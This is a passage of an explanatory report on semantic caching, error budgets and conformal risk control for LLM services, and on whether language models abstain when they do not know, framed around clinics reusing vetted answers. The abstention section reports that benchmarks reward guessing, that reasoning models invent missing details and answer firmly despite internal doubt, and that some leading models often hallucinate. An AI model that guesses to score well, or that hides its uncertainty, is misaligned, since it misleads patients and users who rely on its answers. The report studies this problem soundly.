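AskNivi's software compares each message with 22 descriptions of emergencies and acts on the closest one. Companies that run large chat services use the same kind of comparison to save money. When users ask the same thing in different words, a *semantic cache* sends them a stored answer instead of running the language model again. A clinic with curated answers also has to know whether a text written for one question fits another, although most cached answers are generated text that nobody has checked. Researchers have tested caches on far more questions than a clinic receives.

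### How a cache finds an answer

Like askNivi's software, a cache uses an embedding model to turn each question into a list of numbers, called a vector. Developers train the model so that questions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cache keeps earlier questions with their vectors and answers. When a new question q arrives, the software looks for the stored question k with the highest *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product of the two vectors v divided by their lengths:

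sim(q, k) = (v(q) · v(k)) / (|v(q)| × |v(k)|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and unrelated questions score much lower. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the lookup is a *hit* and the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise it is a *miss*, and the language model writes a new answer, which the cache usually stores. GPTCache, an open-source cache that researchers often use as a baseline, applies one fixed threshold to every question.

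In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, Cui, Ma and Tang (2026) sent 2,000 chat prompts to a heavily loaded server. A cache that answered 483 of them cut the average wait by 32%.

### One added condition

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, call a hit valid if the stored answer fully satisfies the new question, including its factual requirements, constraints and instructions. Similarity between the two questions can't establish this because it doesn't take the stored answer into account.

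Suppose a pharmacy's vetted reply to "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" is yes, with the adult dose. A customer asks, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache at 30 weeks pregnant?" The vectors will be close because both questions are about ibuprofen and headaches, but the answer is now no, unless her doctor has told her otherwise. Legal questions have the same problem. "How much notice must my landlord give me in England?" differs by only one word from the same question about Scotland, where different laws apply.

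A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. Cui and colleagues give a real pair of web searches, "best workout plan for weight loss" and "best workout routine to lose weight", with a similarity of only 0.890. A human reviewer judged that one answer served both. If the pregnant customer's question scores 0.93 against the stored one, no single threshold can accept the harmless workout match and reject the dangerous one. A threshold of 0.88 accepts both, 0.91 accepts only the dangerous match, and 0.95 rejects both.

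A separate threshold for each stored question would help with these two pairs, because the pharmacy could set a high one for ibuprofen and a fitness site a low one for workouts. But valid and invalid matches can have overlapping scores even for a single stored question. "Is ibuprofen OK for a sore head?" should get the pharmacy's standard reply and might score only 0.90. As Zhang and colleagues point out, if an invalid match scores at least as high as a valid one, any threshold low enough to accept the valid match also accepts the invalid one.

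Cui and colleagues measured how fixed thresholds perform on five collections of prompts. At a threshold of 0.97, the cache reused an answer for 66% of chat prompts, 23% of web searches and 0.3% of a mixed collection. In the worst run, about 5% of all questions got a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut reuse by half for chat prompts and by almost two thirds for searches, but 2.6% of questions in the worst run still got a wrong answer.

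Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Similarity*, use similarity only to find a candidate answer, then check whether the new question meets the conditions under which that answer is safe. Their software, SafeCache, extracts conditions from the stored answer and facts from the new question. It matches each condition to the closest fact and averages the mismatches into a risk score. If three conditions match at 0.95 and the condition "not pregnant" matches at 0.10, the average mismatch is only 0.26, which could hide the one mismatch that matters. SafeCache therefore also checks for contradictions, and any contradiction blocks direct reuse. It sends uncertain cases to a verifier or has the model write a new answer.

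This approach suits curated answers well because the pharmacist could write the conditions while approving the text, which should be more reliable than having software extract them. It can't detect a pregnancy that the customer doesn't mention, so the assistant has to ask about pregnancy when the reply depends on it.

### Two error rates

If a cache answers 30% of requests and 3% of those answers are wrong, then 0.9% of all requests get a wrong stored answer. In general,

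errors per request = share of requests reused × errors per reused answer.

The selective risk of a cache is the share of its reused answers that are wrong. Most research on caches instead reports errors per request, which can make a poor cache look safe. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reports both rates in a test where the numbers in the source documents changed after the cache had stored its answers. On one set of conversations, a simple cache gave a wrong stored answer to 51.5% of all questions. Shah's method, which also checks the stored answer against freshly retrieved documents, reduced this to 1.5%. But it reused only 4 answers in 200 questions, and 3 of those 4 were wrong, so almost all of the improvement came from rarely using the cache.

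The rate per request also depends on traffic unrelated to the cache. If a clinic gets 1,000 messages a day, answers 300 of them from its store and gets 9 of those wrong, its error rate per request is 0.9%. Moving 1,000 daily appointment bookings into the same chat lowers that rate to 0.45%, though 9 patients a day still get the wrong text. A clinic should therefore set its limit on errors per reused answer and use the rate per request mainly to estimate how many patients are affected.

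### A budget for each question

vCache replaces the fixed threshold with an *error budget* δ, the share of requests that may get a wrong stored answer. As Cui and colleagues describe it, vCache learns a separate curve for every stored question:

probability that the answer fits = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(s − θ)))

Here s is the similarity, θ is the similarity at which the stored answer fits half the time, and γ sets how steeply the probability rises with s. The data come from misses, when the model writes a new answer and the software checks whether the stored one would also have been correct. Each check adds one label for the stored question.

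A curve based on a few labels may be far off, so vCache works with a deliberately low estimate of the probability, f. It then reuses the stored answer at random, with

probability of reuse = δ / (1 − f), or always if f is at least 1 − δ.

If the error budget is 1% and f is 95%, the cache reuses the stored answer in 20% of cases, so the chance of an error is at most 20% × 5% = 1%. It reuses the answer in only 5% of cases when f is 80%, and in all cases when f is 99% or more. The full rule computes f at several levels of confidence and uses the one that allows the most reuse. The chance of an error stays within the budget for every question as long as the curve has the right shape and the questions keep coming from the same source.

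However, vCache learns slowly. It never reuses an answer whose stored question has fewer than four labels, and in three of Cui and colleagues' collections, 33% to 64% of its decisions concerned such questions. It also used only 12% to 55% of its budget in those collections. *MVR-cache* (2026) improves on vCache's measure of similarity and keeps its decision rule. It reports more hits within the same budget, but in Cui and colleagues' test on web searches, hits rose only from 3.0% to 3.2% of requests at a budget of 1%.

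### Spending the budget where it is safest

Cui and colleagues' own method, Surplus, applies the budget to the whole stream of questions instead of to each one. It groups paraphrases of the same question so that they share labels. It then gives every new question a risk score and sorts the scores into 48 bins, from safest to riskiest. It allows reuse in as many bins as the budget permits, starting with the safest, and recalculates which bins qualify after every 100 questions.

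Every question in a closed bin goes to the model anyway, so labeling it takes no extra model call. These labels are little help in judging the answers that the cache reuses, so Surplus also audits a random 20% of the questions in open bins by sending them to the model. On average, four questions get the stored answer for each one audited, so if the audits find 20 wrong stored answers, about 80 others probably reached users. This estimate is right on average, whatever order the questions arrive in.

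Surplus keeps a running ledger of these errors. It aims for 75% of the budget, to leave a margin, and multiplies that target by a factor g:

g = 1 + (0.75 × δ × t − W) / (0.75 × δ × 1,500), kept between 0.25 and 1.

Here t is the number of questions so far, and W is the estimated number of wrong answers sent. Surplus sets W to the higher of the audit's estimate and its own model's estimate. With an error budget of 1%, it is allowed 75 errors after 10,000 questions. If W is 80, g falls to 0.56, and the target drops from 0.75% to 0.42% until W is back within the allowance.

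The tests used 51,037 chat prompts, 36,000 prompts asking a model to classify something, 120,000 web searches and two collections in which the type of question changed over time. The results for a budget of 1% were:

| Questions | vCache: reused | Wrong per request | Wrong per reused answer | Surplus: reused | Wrong per request | Wrong per reused answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 16.4% | 0.12% | 0.7% | 25.5% | 0.52% | 2.0% |
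| Classification | 17.4% | 0.50% | 2.9% | 25.5% | 0.63% | 2.5% |
| Web searches | 3.5% | 0.41% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 0.66% | 9.6% |
| Classification, sorted by type | 38.9% | 0.37% | 1.0% | 36.4% | 0.65% | 1.8% |
| Mixed collection | 7.6% | 0.41% | 5.4% | 9.5% | 0.64% | 6.7% |

Cui and colleagues report reuse and errors per request, so dividing the errors by the reuse gives the error rate among reused answers. Both methods stayed within the error budget in every row, but about one in ten of the stored answers they returned for web searches was wrong. A 1% budget allows this because it counts errors against all requests, and the caches answered few of the searches.

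Surplus stayed within its budget in all 15 combinations of collection and budget, and vCache did in 14. On the three collections in random order, Surplus reused 40% more answers than vCache. On the chat prompts, about 4% of the additional answers were wrong, compared with 0.7% of vCache's. These extra errors come from using budget that would otherwise go unused, and whether the extra reuse is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do.

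The results also depend on how answers are judged. With the benchmark's own labels, Surplus reused stored answers for 25.5% of the chat prompts. With a small language model as the judge, it did so for about 8.5%, and with a larger, stricter one, 4.8%. Two members of the research group reviewed samples by hand and were stricter than the benchmark on web searches, so the true error rates for web searches are probably higher than in the table.

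### Checking matches after the reply

The cache closest to a store of curated answers is Krites, which Singh, Wang and colleagues at Apple describe in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026). They assume a cache with a *static tier*, which holds answers prepared in advance, and a *dynamic tier*, which holds answers the model generated for earlier users.

If a new question is close enough to one in the static tier, the user gets the prepared answer, as in an ordinary cache. If it falls just short, the user gets a reply from the dynamic tier or the model without any extra wait. A second model then checks whether the prepared answer would have been acceptable. If so, Krites saves it in the dynamic tier under the new wording. For example, the static tier might hold "Can my dog have honey?" The first user who asks "What's the word on my dog having honey?" gets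 a generated reply, but the next gets the prepared answer.

In simulations, Krites raised the share of requests that got an answer from the static tier from 8.2% to 19.4% for chat prompts and from 2.2% to 8.6% for web searches. Singh and colleagues call these answers curated, and write that a larger model, human reviewers or both could prepare them. But nobody reviewed any answers for the simulations. The static tier held the shortest version of each common question from the first 20% of the data, and each was assumed to have a good answer. The results show what share of requests prepared answers could serve, but don't show that users would get better answers.

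The simulation also approved matches without a second model, accepting any match where the benchmark put both questions in the same group. Its gains therefore assume a perfect judge. For the web searches, a small language model had built the groups by linking pairs. If it links A to B and B to C, A and C end up in the same group even if they need different answers.

In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 pairs. With a sample that small, the true rate of disagreement could be about 5%. Singh and colleagues give an upper limit on the errors that such a judge would add:

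added errors per request ≤ ε × p

where p is the share of requests answered with newly approved matches and ε is the judge's rate of false approvals "on judged pairs". The limit holds only if ε is the share of *approved* matches that are wrong, which can be much higher. Suppose the judge checks 1,000 pairs, of which 100 are valid. It approves all 100 and wrongly approves 10 of the other 900. The false approvals are 1% of the judged pairs but 9% of the approved ones. Krites added about 11% of chat requests to the static tier's share. With ε at 1%, the formula gives 0.11% added errors, but if people use all the approved matches equally often, the real figure is about 1%. Invalid pairs may well be the majority in practice, because the simulation checked every question that missed the static tier, however low its similarity.

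A clinic could use the same design with a pharmacist in place of the second model. Since no patient is waiting for the check, the pharmacist could review a day's near misses in one sitting, and each approval would let the clinic reuse its existing answer for another wording of the question.

### A guarantee from labelled examples

A service can also set its threshold once, from a sample of old questions with labels. *Conformal risk control*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, does this in a way that guarantees the average error rate. In the simplest case, where each question counts as either an error or not, the service picks the most lenient threshold that satisfies

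(errors in the sample + 1) / (number of labelled questions + 1) ≤ target.

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next question as an error in advance. Suppose a clinic has 999 old questions, and a nurse has marked whether the closest stored text fits each one. For a target of 1%, the clinic can lower the threshold until it would have sent the wrong text for 9 of the 999, since (9 + 1)/1,000 is 1%. With 99 labelled questions, the threshold must allow no errors, and with fewer than 99, the clinic can't send any stored texts under this method.

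The method requires the questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning each of the 1,000, including the new one, is equally likely to have arrived last. If so, the new question can't be systematically harder than the labelled ones, and the sample is a fair guide to it. The method doesn't depend on how the embedding model works or on whether its scores are calibrated.

The error rate must also never increase when the threshold becomes stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without this condition the method can miss its target by almost any amount. Errors per request meet the condition, because a stricter threshold can remove wrong answers but not add them. Errors per reused answer can increase, however. If 3 of 100 reused answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes 20 right ones, the rate rises from 3% to 3.75%. The basic method therefore controls errors per request, which is the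 less useful of the two rates.

Other methods can limit errors per reused answer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tests several and works out when any method must withhold some answers to meet its error target. If a share μ of all answers would be wrong and the target is α, a system must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them. For example, if the closest stored text is wrong for 40% of a clinic's questions and the clinic accepts 5% errors among the texts it sends, at least 37% of the questions have to go elsewhere, even if the system's score perfectly separates right texts from wrong ones. A clinic can work this out from a small sample before it pays for any software.

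*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that the basic guarantee is an average over both the new question and the labelled sample, so it may not hold for a particular threshold. A clinic with an unlucky sample may get a threshold that allows 2% errors, while another clinic's allows 0.5%. Kotte's methods limit the chance of getting a threshold that allows too many errors to 10%, but they need more labels. To show with 90% confidence that at most 1% of reused answers are wrong, a clinic would need about 230 labelled reuses with no errors.

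### When the questions change

Patients' questions change over time. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves that after such a change, the average error rate is at most the target plus a distance between the old and new data. If 5% of this month's questions concern a vaccine that didn't exist when the nurse labelled the sample, the guaranteed limit on the average error rate rises from 1% to 6%. The clinic can't know this distance until the new questions have arrived.

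Cui and colleagues tested conformal risk control on the classification prompts sorted by type. They set the threshold using the first 10% of the prompts, which contained only some of the types. The target error rate was 1%, but the final rate was between 11% and 13%. The cache reused answers for 62% of the prompts, so a manager who watched only the hit rate would have thought it was working very well.

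Updating the threshold as results come in helps if the change is gradual. In Kotte's tests, when the data changed over time, fixed thresholds missed their targets in 60% of settings and updated ones in 4%. But when Kotte moved thresholds from one dataset to another, both kinds failed in 14 of 16 cases. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found no rule that prevented every violation and still let the system answer a useful share of questions. Updating also requires knowing which answers were wrong, which a clinic learns only if somebody checks them.

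Surplus did better on the sorted prompts because its audits and free labels continue for as long as the cache runs. With neither the free labels nor the ledger, it exceeded its budget by up to 23%, but either one was enough to keep it within budget. The ledger becomes stricter after it detects errors, which corrects the average but doesn't help people who have already received a wrong answer.

Stored answers can also go out of date while the questions stay the same. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) found that similar questions led to the same web pages on stable topics, but often didn't on fast-changing ones. A clinic could link each stored text to the version of the guideline it is based on and, when the guideline changes, stop sending the text until a pharmacist has reread it. A text on how to swallow a tablet will rarely need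 this, but one on who qualifies for a flu vaccine may need it every autumn.

### What doesn't carry over to vetted answers

The methods that learn from misses count a stored answer as wrong if it disagrees with the language model's new one. That is reasonable when the model wrote both. But if a pharmacist approved the stored answer and nobody has checked the new one, the cache would learn to avoid correct answers wherever the model is mistaken.

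*Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache for tasks with known correct answers and found that 62% to 92% of the answers the cache reused were wrong. The model itself was right only 8% to 38% of the time on these tasks. vCache's budget limits how often the cache disagrees with the model, so it doesn't protect against errors they share. A store of verified answers would avoid most of these errors, but the study tested one only on exact repeats of earlier questions, not on paraphrases.

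A clinic therefore needs people to label the matches. With 500 stored texts and at least four labels for each, vCache would need at least 2,000 judgements before it could use every text. Sharing labels among paraphrases, as Surplus does, would reduce that number. Auditing is more manageable. If 300 messages a day match a stored text, a nurse could check 20% of them, or 60 messages, in perhaps an hour or two.

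An error budget also counts every error the same. Ten wrong texts in 1,000 requests use up a 1% budget whether they give the wrong opening hours or tell a pregnant woman to take ibuprofen. A web service that leaves its budget unused pays for model calls it could have avoided, so Cui and colleagues have good reason to use it up. A clinic has no reason to send riskier texts just because it has made few mistakes so far. It should apply the three-cost rule to each question instead. Under vCache, two patients who ask the same thing in the same words could also get different kinds of answer by chance, which the three-cost rule avoids.

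Conformal risk control can give more weight to worse errors, because it works with any loss that has an upper limit and never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A clinic could count a dangerous mismatch as 1 and wrong opening hours as 0.01. A target of 1% would then be far too generous, since it would allow one dangerous mismatch in every 100 requests. A target of 0.1% takes at least 999 labelled questions, and if one question in 2,000 leads to a dangerous mismatch, a sample of 999 has about a 61% chance of containing none. Explicit conditions on each text handle pregnancy, childhood and kidney disease better, and a pharmacist can write them before any patient gets a wrong answer.

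## Tests of whether language models decline when they do not know

When no stored text fits a question, the assistant has to decide whether to send the model's reply. Chow's rule bases this decision on the probability p that the reply is right. For a new question p is unknown, so the router has to estimate it, usually from the model itself.

### What a router can measure

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A router can use the average probability of the tokens in an answer, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, or the *entropy*, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. These numbers are a by-product of writing, so they require almost no extra computation. But Shaikh (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* that many commercial services reveal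 them only after the model has finished, or never. The numbers also reflect doubt about wording as well as doubt about facts. For example, a correct reply could begin with "Yes", "You can" or "Take", and each may have a modest probability even though all three lead to the same advice.

Asking the model how sure it is takes a few extra tokens and works with any service. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites mixed evidence on whether the model's stated confidence is reliable. One team found that, with the right prompt, larger models state better-calibrated probabilities, but several others found that stated confidence is a poor measure of uncertainty and doesn't generalize well to new kinds of question.

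Repeated answers are often a better clue to guessing. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes the *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If ten answers give the same dose in different words, H is 0. If five give one dose and five another, H is 1, and if all ten differ, H is 3.3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The three different dates show that the model was guessing, but a router that uses this check with ten answers must generate all ten instead of one.

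A *probe* is a small classifier that avoids the repetition by using the numbers inside the model as it works. Developers train it to predict whether the answer will be right or how much repeated answers would differ. A probe takes little computing power to run but needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which a clinic that rents a model usually doesn't have. The clinic could pay for a second model to judge each answer, though such judges can give lower scores to answers that express honest doubt, as Gemini Pro did in the Indian maternal health project.

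All of these signals can fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 but never the correct answer, 1. With only two different answers, H can't exceed 1, so a router with a cutoff of 1.5 would have accepted all ten. Similarly, if an outdated dose appears all over the web, a model may repeat it every time with high token probabilities, and a judge that learned from the same pages may agree. Asking twenty times instead of ten doesn't help, because repetition measures only how stable the answer is. Catching these mistakes requires a source outside the model, such as a current guideline, a pharmacist or another model that makes different mistakes.

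### Why guessing pays

Models first learn by imitating a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. Facts such as birthdays, unlike spelling, follow no pattern that a model can learn. For these facts, the researchers expect the error rate after this stage to be at least the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

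Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, and compare it with others on standard tests, or *benchmarks*. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give some, but "I don't know" could still score lower under its marking guide than a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both know 60 of the answers. On the other 40, Model A says that it doesn't know, while Model B guesses and has a 20% chance of being right each time. Model B gets 8 of the 40 right and 32 wrong. A right answer earns one point, and the scores depend on the penalty for a wrong one:

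| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (most benchmarks) | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 9 | 60 | −220 |

Under the usual grading, Model B scores higher, so a developer who wants to lead the rankings has a reason to release it. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, because a model whose search finds nothing useful still scores higher by guessing than by declining to answer.

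Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is therefore 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for 75%, which doesn't match its formula.) This is the scoring in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* with every score divided by 1 − t, so answering still has a positive expected score only when the probability of being right is above the threshold.

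Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and formerly in the American SAT. The new demand is that benchmarks state how confident a model should be before it answers, and that the best-known benchmarks adopt this practice. If the threshold is stated, one model can be the best at every level of caution, whereas an unstated penalty favours whichever model happens to suit it. Developers can ignore a separate test for hallucinations if the best-known benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

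The proof covers only the first stage of training. For the later stages, Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives but did not test the argument by training models under different grading. Kirichenko and colleagues supply some of the missing evidence with tests of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that software can verify as correct, made the model less likely to abstain when it should.

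In Moon's experiments, small models hardly changed their behaviour when the stated threshold rose, so the proposal to print thresholds in benchmarks may do little by itself. Kalai and colleagues could reply that developers train models for whatever the rankings measure, so the rankings have to change first. That seems plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether companies would respond this way.

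Critics of this grading also disagree about which tasks need a penalty. Kalai and colleagues would add thresholds to SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, applies the same criticism mainly to factual questions, because an attempt that might fail can still be useful when a model is writing new code. The distinction makes sense for a programmer, who can run the code and discard it if it fails, but a patient can't safely test a dose that way.

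Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad. It also has no category for a reply that hedges, leaves out a doubtful detail or asks a question, although asking a question is often the right response in a clinic.

### Questions that nobody could answer

The question about Kalai's birthday has a definite answer, even if the model doesn't know it, but many questions have none as they are worded. Kirichenko and colleagues collected over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets, which also contain answerable ones, and sorted them into six kinds. The dog example in this table comes from their paper, and the other examples are invented.

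| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What caused my multiple sclerosis? |
| False premise | Why do antibiotics cure flu so quickly? |
| Stale information | Who gets a free flu vaccine this winter? |
| Subjective | Is a home birth more rewarding than a hospital birth? |
| Missing context | My dog is on 5 mg/kg of prednisone. How much is that? |
| Unclear intent | When does the clinic open? (It has two sites.) |

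Some of the mathematics and science questions were made by deleting the information before the final question. A model passed if it withheld a definite answer, whether by admitting ignorance, asking for details or pointing out the false premise. This is broader than abstention as defined here, which doesn't include asking for details, such as the dog's weight in the earlier example. A small language model marked the answers and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

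The 20 models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Their success at abstaining ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Making the model bigger barely helped. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) abstained about as well on average as the version with 8 billion.

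*Reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, were worse at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from, and abstention fell by 24% on average. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a firm answer even when there were doubts in their intermediate steps. Allowing more steps raised accuracy on answerable problems but generally made abstention worse. Telling the models to watch for unanswerable questions helped, though the team doubts that prompting can solve the underlying problem.

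*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to indicate this in their replies. If that holds for other models, a probe of their internal states could catch unanswerable questions that their replies don't flag.

Agreement across repeated answers is a worse guide here. If a model assumes each time that the dog weighs 20 kg, it will answer 100 mg all ten times, and the semantic entropy will be 0. For dose questions, a clinic could have the software check that the question gives a weight before it scores anything.

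All of these models are old by December 2026 standards, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on current ones. The 24% fall is therefore good evidence about how reasoning training affected abstention in 2025, but weak evidence about today's models.

### How often the leading models guess

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields including health, law and software engineering. The original *AA-Omniscience* had 6,000 questions, which a language-model agent wrote from academic and industry sources. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between the models.

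The test's *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The metric is how often a model guesses wrongly among the questions it doesn't get right, which differs from the share of its answers that are wrong.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported rates on the earlier version of the test of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. These large differences among the strongest models suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

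The rate can mislead if a buyer looks at it alone. Here are two invented models that each receive 1,000 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 900 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6.3% |
| Model Y | 400 | 90 | 510 | 15% | 18.4% |

Model X is four times as likely as Model Y to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but it usually does know, so it makes fewer mistakes. A clinic should prefer Model X for these questions, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

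Choosing between real models is harder. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to estimate how each model would handle 1,000 questions. The last column applies Chow's penalties of 1 for a declined question and 20 for a wrong answer, and counts partial answers as declined.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Total penalty |
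|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 20 | 500 | 900 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 45 | 375 | 1,275 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 3,675 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right but has by far the highest penalty. Gemini 4 Carbon gives 100 more right answers than Argon and 25 more wrong ones, which is better only if a wrong answer is less than about five times as bad as a declined question. These totals come from difficult questions that the models answered from memory. A clinic's assistant would get easier questions and could look things up, so the clinic would have to repeat the calculation on its own messages.

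The net score takes away one point for a wrong answer, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues would set for a confidence threshold of 50%. AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in the company's overall index, so some guessing now lowers a model's score in a prominent ranking. But to get the highest net score, a model should still answer when it is 60% sure, while a clinic with a threshold of 95% would want it to decline.

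Companies also publish their own hallucination rates. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% when it announced GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis found a rate of about 50% for the same model, so OpenAI presumably used easier questions or divided the number of hallucinations by all of the model's replies. OpenAI's figures can't be compared with Artificial Analysis's unless both state what they counted.

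### Declining questions the model could have answered

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, but it would be useless, and people dislike assistants that keep refusing. Argon left about half the questions without a full answer, but its published scores don't show how many of those it would have got right if it had tried.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this failure by measuring *precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so they concentrated on the questions that models should have declined but didn't. But precision depends on the mix of questions, as the share of real alarms did for askNivi, and most of the questions a clinic receives have an answer. If a model abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 5% of answerable ones, its precision is 92% when half the questions are unanswerable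 and about 39% when only one in 20 is.

Researchers can count the right answers that an assistant withholds only by making it answer every question and marking the results. Shaikh did this in August 2026 while testing a router that passes work from a small model to a larger one.

### Handing over in the middle of an answer

Most routers choose a model before it starts writing or check the answer once it's complete. In Shaikh's method, the software decides while the small model is writing. After each token, it updates b, the probability that the finished answer will be right. Suppose the small model is right on 60% of tasks, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the next token shows a level of uncertainty (entropy) twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, the odds halve to 0.75 and b drops to 43%. Three such tokens bring b to 16%. The software learns these ratios from answers that people or tests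 have already marked right or wrong, because a model can be wrong with low entropy or right with high entropy.

The simplest rule is to hand over when that costs less than finishing the answer:

b < q − γ/L + (T − t) × κ/L

Here q is the probability that the larger model is right, γ is the penalty for handing over, L is the penalty for a wrong answer, κ is the penalty for each token written and T − t is the number of tokens still to write. If q is 90%, γ is 0.15 and L is 1, the threshold at the end of the answer is 75%. With 39 tokens left and κ at 0.002, the threshold is 82.8%, because handing over early avoids the penalty for writing those tokens.

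This rule hands over too soon, since it ignores how much the next few tokens could reveal at almost no cost. In a simulation with these numbers and a small model that was right 60% of the time, the rule passed on 62% of tasks after a single token and 68% in all. A better rule, which takes into account the value of waiting, passed on only 40%. It got 96.0% of tasks right instead of 93.4% and cost less. (The larger model alone got 90.1%, but the simulation made it equally reliable on easy and hard tasks, which flatters any mixture of the two.)

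Shaikh then made some wrong answers in the simulation look exactly like right ones, so that no threshold could separate them. When 30% of wrong answers were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of tasks handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the small model was wrong as often as before.

The test on real models used 257 short programming tasks whose answers software could check by running them. The small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 62.3%, and the larger one, with 7 billion, solved 80.9%. The router handed a task to the larger model whenever b fell below 50%. It did so on 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and the two models together solved 74.7%. They wrote 2% fewer tokens in total than the small model did alone. A router that waited for complete answers needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone to solve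 75%. Shaikh counted tokens from both models equally, but the larger model's tokens cost more to produce, so the figures don't show how much money either router would save.

The published totals allow a rough estimate of how many handovers were needless. The larger model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, and failed 6 of the 160 that the small one solved. If those proportions held among the 95 tasks that the router passed on, the small model would have failed about 60 of them and solved about 35. The router also failed to pass on about 37 tasks that the small model got wrong. Both errors were therefore common, as one would expect from a signal of moderate quality. The estimate of b separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.51 near the start and 0.76 at the end, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

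The larger model's 80.9% also overstates how much it can help, because it solved only 56% of the tasks on which the smaller one needed help. A nurse's overall accuracy may likewise overstate how much the nurse can help with the questions an assistant finds hardest. Shaikh tested only one pair of small models on one kind of task, and didn't test the better rule from the simulation on them.

A clinic that hands over to a nurse gains little from stopping the model early. The tokens saved cost almost nothing compared with the nurse's time, and the estimate of b is best once the answer is complete. The assistant should finish the draft and keep it hidden until the router has decided. Otherwise, a patient may read the text as it appears and act on an answer that the router then rejects.

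## CataractBot: curated answers that doctors check after they are sent

An assistant can also show its draft immediately and have an expert check it afterwards. CataractBot does this on WhatsApp for people about to have cataract surgery, which replaces the eye's clouded lens, and for the relatives who look after them. Microsoft Research built it with Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, where patients began using it in late 2023.

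### From the question to the green tick

Suppose a patient asks when she can wash her hair after the operation. OpenAI's GPT-4 first classifies the question as medical. A search then finds the three most relevant passages in the hospital's documents, such as its post-surgery instructions, and GPT-4 writes a reply from them. If the passages don't contain the answer, she gets a fixed message saying the bot doesn't know. Although the hospital curated the documents, the reply is generated, and it becomes a curated answer only if the hospital's experts approve it and store it for later patients.

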